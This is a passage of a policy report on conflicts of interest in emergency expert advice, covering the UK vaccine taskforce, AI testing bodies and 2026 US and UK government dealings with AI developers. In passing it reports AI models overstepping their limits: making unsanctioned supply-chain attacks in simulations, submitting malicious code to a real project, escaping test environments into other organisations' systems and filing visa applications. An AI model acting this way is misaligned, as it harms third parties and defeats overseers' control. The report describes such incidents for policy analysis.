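*First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) describes the UK government's vaccine team in early 2020 as a small group of civil servants with little experience of the pharmaceutical industry and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Kate Bingham invested in biotechnology companies as a managing partner of SV Health Investors. She joined the team's outside advisory board in April, and on 5 May the Health Secretary asked her to chair a new version of the taskforce, led by industry experts.

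She accepted the next day, on conditions that included a direct line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. The post was unpaid, and she understood that there had been no open competition for it. Officials examined her work and investments, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She left Oxford University's advisory board on spin-out companies and the board of Alchemab, a biotechnology firm, partly to free up time. Her appointment letter arrived on 15 May, so the government had seriously vetted a senior outsider in about nine days, during a pandemic.

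Her firm also committed not to invest any of its funds in Covid vaccine companies while she was in the job. International Biotechnology Trust, a listed investment fund that the firm managed, stopped buying and selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after she left. Those shares made up a significant part of the trust's benchmark index, so the freeze prevented it from balancing its holdings. The trust's investors bore that risk, even though they had not taken the government job themselves.

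A freeze is weaker than divestment. It stops a firm from trading on what its partner learns in government, but any vaccine shares it already holds can still rise if the partner's decisions go well. In this case the interest was probably small compared with the incentive to find a vaccine that worked. The interest would be more troubling if the holding were mostly in one company.

The rules also did not cover personal connections. Bingham had known Vallance since 2006, and he had sat on the scientific advisory board of a dementia fund that her firm managed. She had backed her deputy, Clive Dix, as chief executive of two companies. Dix was also executive chairman of the drug discovery company C4X Discovery throughout his time at the taskforce. Bingham had been at university with Boris Johnson, and his sister had married a cousin of Bingham's mother. Bingham's husband was a Treasury minister.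 She says she and Johnson were not very close and she is not political.

These connections suggest a small trusted circle, like the one investors seem to have expected around Geithner. None of the connections is improper. Perhaps a few dozen people in the country had the right experience, so it would have been strange if they had not known each other.

The taskforce's steering group had 11 members. Four came directly from the life sciences industry, including Steve Bates, who ran its trade association, the BioIndustry Association. The others had mostly worked in the civil service, defence or public health. Dix's team of industry specialists assessed the candidate vaccines and recommended which to buy. Maddy McTernan, who came from the company that manages the government's shareholdings, then led the negotiations. A committee of ministers made the large spending decisions, and officials made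 the smaller ones. The Business Secretary answered to Parliament.

That division of labour was probably a better safeguard than the forms. One person knew a vaccine company's scientists, another settled the price, and neither could commit the largest sums. But the industry team still drew up the list of options, and ministers who knew little about vaccines would have struggled to see what was missing. Bingham says nobody in the taskforce was involved with a Covid vaccine company, which made a biased list much less likely.

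Bingham also used her independence to resist the government's own preferences, something an official hoping for promotion might have found harder. When Johnson told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it", she replied that her task was to find a safe and effective one wherever it came from.

### What the inquiry made of it

The Covid-19 Inquiry's later reports are very favourable to the taskforce. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, published with her report on vaccines in April 2026, Hallett called its work "excellent" and wanted future plans to include setting up specialist taskforces quickly. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020, before any other European country. One study estimated that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England by March 2023.

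The taskforce was only one reason for the vaccine programme's success. Hallett also pointed to decades of earlier research, the regulator's faster approvals and the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail. The same government's programme for drug treatments during the pandemic offers a rough comparison. In a hearing transcribed by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a lawyer for clinically vulnerable families credited Bingham and Dix with "the gold standard of independence and impact" and called the drug programme slower and more bureaucratic. This is consistent with the view that industry leadership helped, but vaccines also had more money and a higher priority.

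Hallett recommended a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs. Officials could then check members' interests before an emergency. The next taskforce would also depend less on luck, since in 2020 the chief scientific adviser happened to have spent years running drug research.

The government's purchases of protective equipment went much worse. The government set up a High Priority Lane for offers that came through ministers, MPs and officials. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) found that the lane tended to favour suppliers connected to the government and should never have existed. The government wasted almost £10 billion of the roughly £15 billion it spent, although overbuying and poor data also contributed. The inquiry blamed a lack of readiness rather than bad intentions, and MLex's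 *UK Covid inquiry presses need for accountability, transparency in procurement* (2026) reported that the inquiry had found no evidence of corruption by ministers and officials.

Personal connections helped people get a hearing with both the vaccine taskforce and the buyers of protective equipment. At the taskforce, specialists then compared the vaccines before anyone signed a contract. The equipment buyers had far more offers to assess and too few people who knew the market, so an introduction from an MP counted for more than it should have.

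### Moncef Slaoui's contract

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, had a larger conflict of interest. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had led GSK's vaccine business and sat on the board of Moderna, which was developing one of the leading Covid vaccines. When the government chose him in May 2020, he resigned from Moderna's board and sold his Moderna holdings, worth about $12 million. He kept about $10 million of GSK shares, which he described as his retirement savings, and said he would not have taken the job if he'd been required to sell them.

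As a government employee, he would have needed a waiver to work on GSK's vaccine while he held GSK shares. The government instead hired him as a contractor for a dollar, which put him outside the criminal law on conflicts of interest and the usual requirement to disclose his finances. He promised to donate any increase in the shares' value to medical research, but he would still have lost money if they fell, so he had some reason to avoid decisions that would hurt the company.

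In July Warp Speed agreed to pay GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion. Weissman told the BMJ that Slaoui's arrangement was improper and that Slaoui should be dismissed at once. Weissman also said that direct investments create a bias that nobody can remove, even with good intentions.

The results give no sign that he steered the programme towards GSK. US regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines first, in December 2020, and the Sanofi and GSK vaccine fell behind after disappointing early results. Warp Speed had also backed several companies using different technologies, so bias in any one choice would have mattered less. But a good outcome is weak evidence of how the decisions were made, and the public had little other evidence.

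Selling the Moderna shares was clearly right. Otherwise Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, would have made a fortune from one of its greatest successes, and many people would have doubted the choice of vaccine. The GSK shares are a harder question. If Slaoui really was the best person available and would have refused to sell, a few months' delay in finding someone else could have led to many more deaths than a biased contract. But the government could have hired him on nearly the same terms under an open waiver. The contractor arrangement let officials avoid writing down why the country needed him, which contracts he had to stay away from, and who would handle them, all of which a waiver would have required.

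### What strict rules cost

Strict rules put off some of the people an emergency body most needs. A successful executive may have most of their wealth in one company, sometimes in shares they cannot yet sell, as staff at AI developers often do. If the rules require them to give up that wealth for six months of unpaid work, those who accept will tend to be very rich, very public-spirited or close to retirement. They may be excellent, but someone who left the industry ten years ago may not know how its current products fail.

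The Food Standards Agency rejects a blanket ban on advisers with industry funding because a ban could lead to less well-founded advice and worse results for the public. This argument is convincing in fields where industry pays for much of the research, but weaker where universities have plenty of independent experts. Officials can also easily come to believe that someone is irreplaceable because they have not looked for anyone else.

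Recusal can remove the person who best understands a failing product just when the body needs to discuss it. Hearing that person as a witness preserves most of their knowledge, as long as someone who stays for the decision can understand what they said. A body with no such member has to choose between relying on a conflicted expert and making an uninformed decision, and no rule about interests can give it a better option during the emergency.

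Some of these problems are easier to deal with before an emergency. A government can postpone the tax on shares that recruits have to sell and compensate them for lost income. It can also check the interests of likely recruits before it needs them, and decide who would take over any matters they must stand aside from. In 2020 the check on Bingham's interests took nine days, much longer than AIG had in 2008 or the airlines had during the ash crisis.

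## Government AI experts and independent review panels

Officials can avoid relying on a developer's word about its own model either by employing people who can test the model or by asking outside experts to review the developer's findings. The UK Treasury had very few staff with comparable expertise in 2008, and during the Deepwater Horizon spill the US government had to assemble a team of scientists while the oil was flowing.

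Government employees are easier to reach at night and to trust with secrets than outside reviewers, and they can repeat a test whenever a new model appears. But no government can employ a specialist in everything an AI model might do. A team that measures how well models break into computer networks may have nobody who can judge a new result in number theory. Outside reviewers can fill such gaps if somebody picks the right ones and gives them enough information.

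### The AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes the first approach. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has more than 100 technical staff. The UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute's testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

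Several of AISI's leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. According to AISI, Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. An AISI job advert also mentions former Anthropic staff.

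It would be hard to build such a team without hiring from AI developers, because few people elsewhere have worked on the most capable models. A former OpenAI researcher is likely to know which questions the company would prefer not to answer, but may also share its assumptions about which risks are serious, which is how cultural capture would start. Leung's two jobs give AISI's findings a short route to the Prime Minister, which would help in an emergency, but the Prime Minister may also hear the same person's view through both roles.

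AISI pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Its 2025 job adverts offered total packages of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the allowance made up more than half of the package at the top of that range. These packages are generous by civil service standards, but a senior researcher at an AI developer can earn several times as much. AISI's staff therefore have some reason not to annoy companies that might later hire them.

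AISI is part of a government department, so the general civil service rules on interests apply to its employees. They must declare any shareholdings their official position could help them benefit from, and follow the department's instructions about keeping or selling them. They may also need permission to take an outside job for up to two years after they leave.

AISI's greatest weakness is that it needs developers' consent. No UK law obliges a company to let it test a model before release, so it works through agreements with developers, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could give it less time with the next model, or no access at all.

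This does not seem to have silenced AISI so far. In September 2026 it published a finding that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, which tamper with software that other people go on to use, than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI still let AISI test a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. But one company's cooperation outside an emergency is weak evidence of what another would do during an emergency that its own model had caused.

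### Breaking into Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to be hard to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network until April. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in.

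OpenAI had already said in September that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities at first. The rating restricted what OpenAI could sell, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate the danger. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and investors may like to hear that a model is exceptionally powerful. AISI did not have to weigh these motives because it could watch what the models did, and it concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating.

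The test measures what the models can do, but is less informative about how much harm the public versions could cause. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which presumably required OpenAI's help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had tried only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it expected to test other companies' models later. The test could not have shown a minister that day whether a rival's newest model could do the same.

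Independent testing can also cause incidents. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though AISI found no resulting harm. AISI published an incident report and, in October, described the changes it had made to its security and the work that remained.

### Washington and Brussels

The closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release, so its access also began with the companies' consent.

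Most of the US government's AI expertise may be at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, rather than at CAISI. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for dangers, that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is right, the US is much less dependent on developers than it looks, but the public cannot judge how well the NSA does the job.

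The EU has legal powers that AISI lacks. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies that refuse. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office and can formally alert the office when the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk at EU level. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

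The Commission selects up to 60 experts to serve renewable two-year terms on the panel. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and may not seek or take instructions from anyone. Each must publicly declare their interests. SAGE's guidance is less strict. The drawback is that current employees of developers cannot join, so the AI Office would have to hear from them as witnesses.

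Panel members also have other jobs, so they can't replace a hundred full-time testers. They are better suited to giving a second opinion on the testers' findings. A body with AISI's staff and the Commission's legal powers would be stronger than either institution.

### Two cryptography findings

In the week of 30 November 2026, the public learned of two separate sets of AI discoveries about encryption, and many people confused them. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Much of it involves lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

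Anthropic's published results are about lattices, so they concern the replacement encryption. NIST and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of academic and industry cryptographers, each assessed them. The other discoveries concern encryption already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them privately to the US government, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later confirmed that there had been a valid discovery.

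| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Who checked them | CIRG, NIST and anyone who cared to read the papers | The US government and, to an unknown extent, the NCSC |
| How long it took | 14 days for CIRG and about 17 for NIST | Unknown |
| What reviewers could see | Draft papers with machine-checked proofs | Unknown |
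| Who chose the reviewers | Anthropic chose which cryptographers got the drafts | The companies went to the US government, which told the NCSC |
| What stayed with the firms | The models, and a full record of what they had tried | The models, and control over who else learned the methods, subject to consultation with the government |

### The lattice papers

According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic shared its drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. By the last weekend of November, rumours had spread that a developer had found a way to break widely used encryption.

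CIRG appeared that weekend. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, announced the group. Weis then clarified that it was independent and "not an Anthropic group". CIRG's website did not explain how it would choose incidents to review or whether it had any formal authority.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on 30 November, the same day as the papers. The main result is a method by which a quantum computer could attack certain lattice problems. It matters because the number of steps the attack needs rises slowly as the lattices get bigger. If n is the size of each building block in the lattice, and the number of steps in an attack grows like 2ⁿ, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The number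 of steps in Anthropic's attack grows more like n to the power of log n, so the same doubling raises it from 2⁶⁴ to only 2⁸¹.

Those simple formulas leave out a great deal, including the number of blocks. Adding blocks very quickly increases the computation the new attack needs. The US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. Even against their smallest versions, CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far beyond anyone's reach. CIRG expected the new attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. It also urged NIST to standardise more systems based on other kinds of mathematics.

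A computer had checked Anthropic's proofs, but the papers still needed human reviewers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who later joined CIRG, had explained why in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (July 2026). If an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A subtler result may come with a machine-checked proof, but the proof is only as useful as the wording of the theorem, and often only an expert can tell whether the theorem means what people think it means. The lattice attack was in the second category because nobody could run it.

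The reviewers also had to take some things on trust. Anthropic told them that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, but this is reassuring only if Anthropic searched thoroughly. CIRG urged developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each, which suggests that it wanted more detail than it had. CIRG also used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost, so the reviewers relied partly on the kind of tools that developers make.

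CIRG's member list gives company affiliations for 4 of the 21 cryptographers: IBM Research, the cryptography firms QEDIT and Duality Technologies, and the venture capital firm a16z. None of the 21 lists Anthropic or OpenAI, and all serve in a personal capacity. Their academic stake may matter more. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, and several other members have spent much of their careers on lattices. They have some reason to hope that the standards survive, but they are also among the people most likely to spot a flaw.

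NIST has a similar stake because it chose the standards. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in them. The statement gave no technical details, and the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) complained about this in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

Publishing the papers made these stakes much less worrying, because anyone with the right training could then look for a mistake without an invitation from Anthropic. The next day, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) gave the reading of an outside security firm, Trail of Bits, and agreed that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

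### The unpublished weaknesses

The public still knows very little about the other discoveries. VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The private conversations had been going on since the summer.

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

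The NCSC's confirmation carries some weight because the agency is part of GCHQ, which has its own cryptographers. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had heard about the discovery from the US through classified channels, and that Whitehouse said questions about who had made it were for the NSA. Outsiders can't tell whether British mathematicians reproduced the work, read it closely or accepted the US account of it.

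In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. The separate findings are somewhat reassuring because two teams are less likely to make the same mistake, but the companies did not say in the statement whether they had found the same weaknesses.

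Outsiders had to piece together the rest. Soghoian writes that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance had flagged. Valsorda inferred that the secret might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks that are impractical to carry out. VandeHei, by contrast, wrote that the developers had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

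The official advice leaves it unclear how urgent the problem is. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC, which also knew of the discovery, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies may be acting cautiously, or they may know something the NCSC doesn't, and a hospital deciding how much to spend next year has no way to find out which.

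### A request to stop

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed the request. Three days later, Reuters reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, that Google's had nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

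The joint statement did not mention a pause. It said that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to continue its research would also make it. VandeHei reported that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work, which is a reasonable argument for stopping.

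Even the NSA, with all its mathematicians, seems to have depended on the companies. It knew about the research because they had told it, and as far as anyone has reported, it asked them to stop rather than ordering them to. To know whether they had stopped, it would have had to take their word for it or see what their models were doing. Its expertise in codes gave it a good chance of judging the discoveries, but not of knowing what else was happening inside the companies.

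The NSA is not a neutral reviewer either. It protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so it can gain from keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, and points out that only people with access to classified information can say. There is no public evidence that it did. But a government that takes advice on disclosure only from its codebreakers has its own conflict of interest to manage.

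### Who may see the evidence

Secrecy was probably right at first, since publishing an attack before people have replaced the vulnerable encryption could help criminals and hostile states. But it also means far fewer people can check the work. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the discoveries are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. So the people who know enough to correct a misleading public account are not free to do so.

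The pool of available experts may soon shrink. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, and would give the agency a first look at significant findings. These clearances normally require US citizenship. At least 5 of CIRG's 21 members work outside the US, in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. If similar rules applied to reviewers, a panel like CIRG would lose some of its members.

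AISI faces a milder version of this problem. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some roles require vetting. According to AISI, the middle level of clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires at least ten. A researcher who moved to the UK last year could test a new model but might not be allowed to read the intelligence about how someone was using it. Vetting can also take months, so a government that wants independent reviewers for a secret finding has to clear them before it knows what the finding will be.

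## How AI developers take part in emergency decisions now

Even a government with its own testers and cleared reviewers would have to contact the developer in an AI emergency, because testers can find out what a model can do but not who has recently used it or how to switch part of it off. When the US government forced two of Anthropic's most advanced models off the market in June 2026, it seems to have given the order first and worked out the details with the company afterwards.

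### What only the staff know

Suppose hackers are using a commercial AI model to break into hospital networks, and an emergency body has until evening to decide whether to restrict the model. The developer's staff could give the body information that hardly anyone else has.

| What staff know | Why the body needs it | What outsiders could check that day |
|---|---|---|
| How the company trained the model | Whether its other models are likely to behave the same way | Very little without the company's records |
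| Internal tests, including failures and staff warnings | Whether the company had seen the problem before | Government testers could repeat a test, but only if they knew of it |
| Unreleased models | Whether something more capable is already running inside the company | Almost nothing, unless the company had already given officials access |
| Usage logs | Who is using the model for the attacks, and how many victims there are | The victims' own records, which would be incomplete |
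| How to withdraw or alter the model | How fast the company could block the attacks, and what else would stop working | Whether the public service was off, but not whether copies were still running internally |

A company could slant its forecasts more easily than its records. Officials can demand a copy of the usage logs, and an inquiry can check them for gaps later. But if an engineer forecasts that blocking the attacks without a full shutdown would take three days, perhaps a dozen people in the world could contradict that. The company loses revenue while the model is off, so its estimates of the harm from a shutdown will probably be too high.

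Unreleased models are harder still, because officials can't ask about a model they have never heard of. The US government learned of the recent discoveries about encryption, and of some accidents, because the companies reported them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

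No single employee is likely to know all of this. The people who read the logs usually didn't train the model, and the chief executive, whom the White House invites, may know less of the detail than either group.

### Nineteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government certain advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that officials can review a model for up to 30 days, mainly for hacking ability and other security risks. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

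Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic, in a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. This included foreigners who worked for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Lawfare, the US had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

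Anthropic said the letter, which it received on a Friday afternoon, did not specify the security concerns. The company called the order a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it.

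The order is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have captured the US government, because officials moved against a leading developer very quickly and at great expense to it. But they may have known too little about what they were ordering. Their rule about foreigners also shut out Americans and barred some of the engineers who might have added safeguards. Someone who managed Anthropic's user accounts could have explained in a few minutes why Americans would lose access. Or officials may have understood all this and used export law because it was the fastest way to get a complete shutdown. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the order and the advice behind it.

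According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for when to use it. Without a standard for how dangerous a model must be before the government may withdraw it, technical experts advising the government cannot know which question to answer.

The government lifted the export controls in stages. Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change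 to additional safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic probably had more influence over the end of the ban than over its start, because it built the safeguards and its staff were the obvious people to explain why they worked. This was a good use of a developer's knowledge if government testers checked the explanation, but otherwise officials depended on the company for the decision that mattered most to it.

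OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing to limits in advance. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted users, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is now voluntary "in name only" and is licensing in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

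Early access should help in an emergency, since officials would already have used the model and would know whom to call. The secrecy is more worrying, because a few officials and company staff will negotiate over one model after another, and outsiders will have no record to help them judge whether the officials have started to adopt the company's views.

### Six signatures

On 29 September Trump invited the heads of the big technology companies to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. The meeting followed a series of accidents in which models broke out of their test environments.

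The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor checks the controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

These measures are sensible, but they do not involve the government. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves. Much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. None of the four layers includes telling an official when something goes wrong, which is what an emergency body would need most.

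Participants disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", whereas the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, which leaves a gap because they rent out data centres that run other companies' models, and an emergency body might need their help to shut a model down.

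### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are all officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary are also members. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the defense secretary and Sacks.

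None of the four officials named to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force works for an AI developer. The task force is to consult developers, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, which gives it the access to authority that an emergency body needs. However, Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget and no legal powers of its own.

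A rule that only officials may be members may not fully keep out the AI industry's outlook. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, and Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Their experience is useful to a task force whose four leaders come from law, business and investment rather than AI research. But they could also bring the industry's view of a problem to its meetings, even if no one from a developer attends.

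Ferguson's FTC, by contrast, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. He can press companies for records that the task force cannot demand. But an engineer may hesitate to report an accident to a group that includes the official investigating an earlier one.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other failures. In Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the leaders warn that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

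The warning has some force even without a law behind it, because the June order showed what the Commerce Department could do. But fear of a shutdown may make a company slower to report something that nobody else has noticed. Those at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have a similar organisation, but it operates under a law that also gives a public regulator power over it.

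The task force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering threats to infrastructure, biological and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". These advisers are probably the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), Sacks co-chairs the council, and its first members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. Only one of the first 13 members worked at a university, which AIP, a physics organisation, called a striking departure from earlier councils.

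If the council writes the report, people who run or fund AI companies will be advising on how far the government should hold those companies accountable. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the accord. Writing the report may give company leaders and funders more influence than a seat on the task force would, because the report is likely to supply the list of options. The White House has said it will appoint more members, and including a few independent AI researchers would help a good deal.

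By November, the independence of the government's own testers was also in question. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the President's vocabulary. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. This could get advice to the President's staff faster in an emergency. But the centre is one of the few places where officials can check a developer's claims, and its findings will be less useful if its staff worry about what the White House wants to hear. Advisers can start guessing what their government will accept even without a commercial stake, as SAGE's modellers did.

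The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had instead called for a government working group led by impartial experts. That would reduce the task force's dependence on outside advice, but few impartial people know how the newest models work.

### Company chiefs, colonels and advisers

The leaders of AI developers have previously held more formal advisory roles. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose purpose, according to the American Presidency Project, was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its 22 original members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as well as academics, public officials and civil rights leaders.

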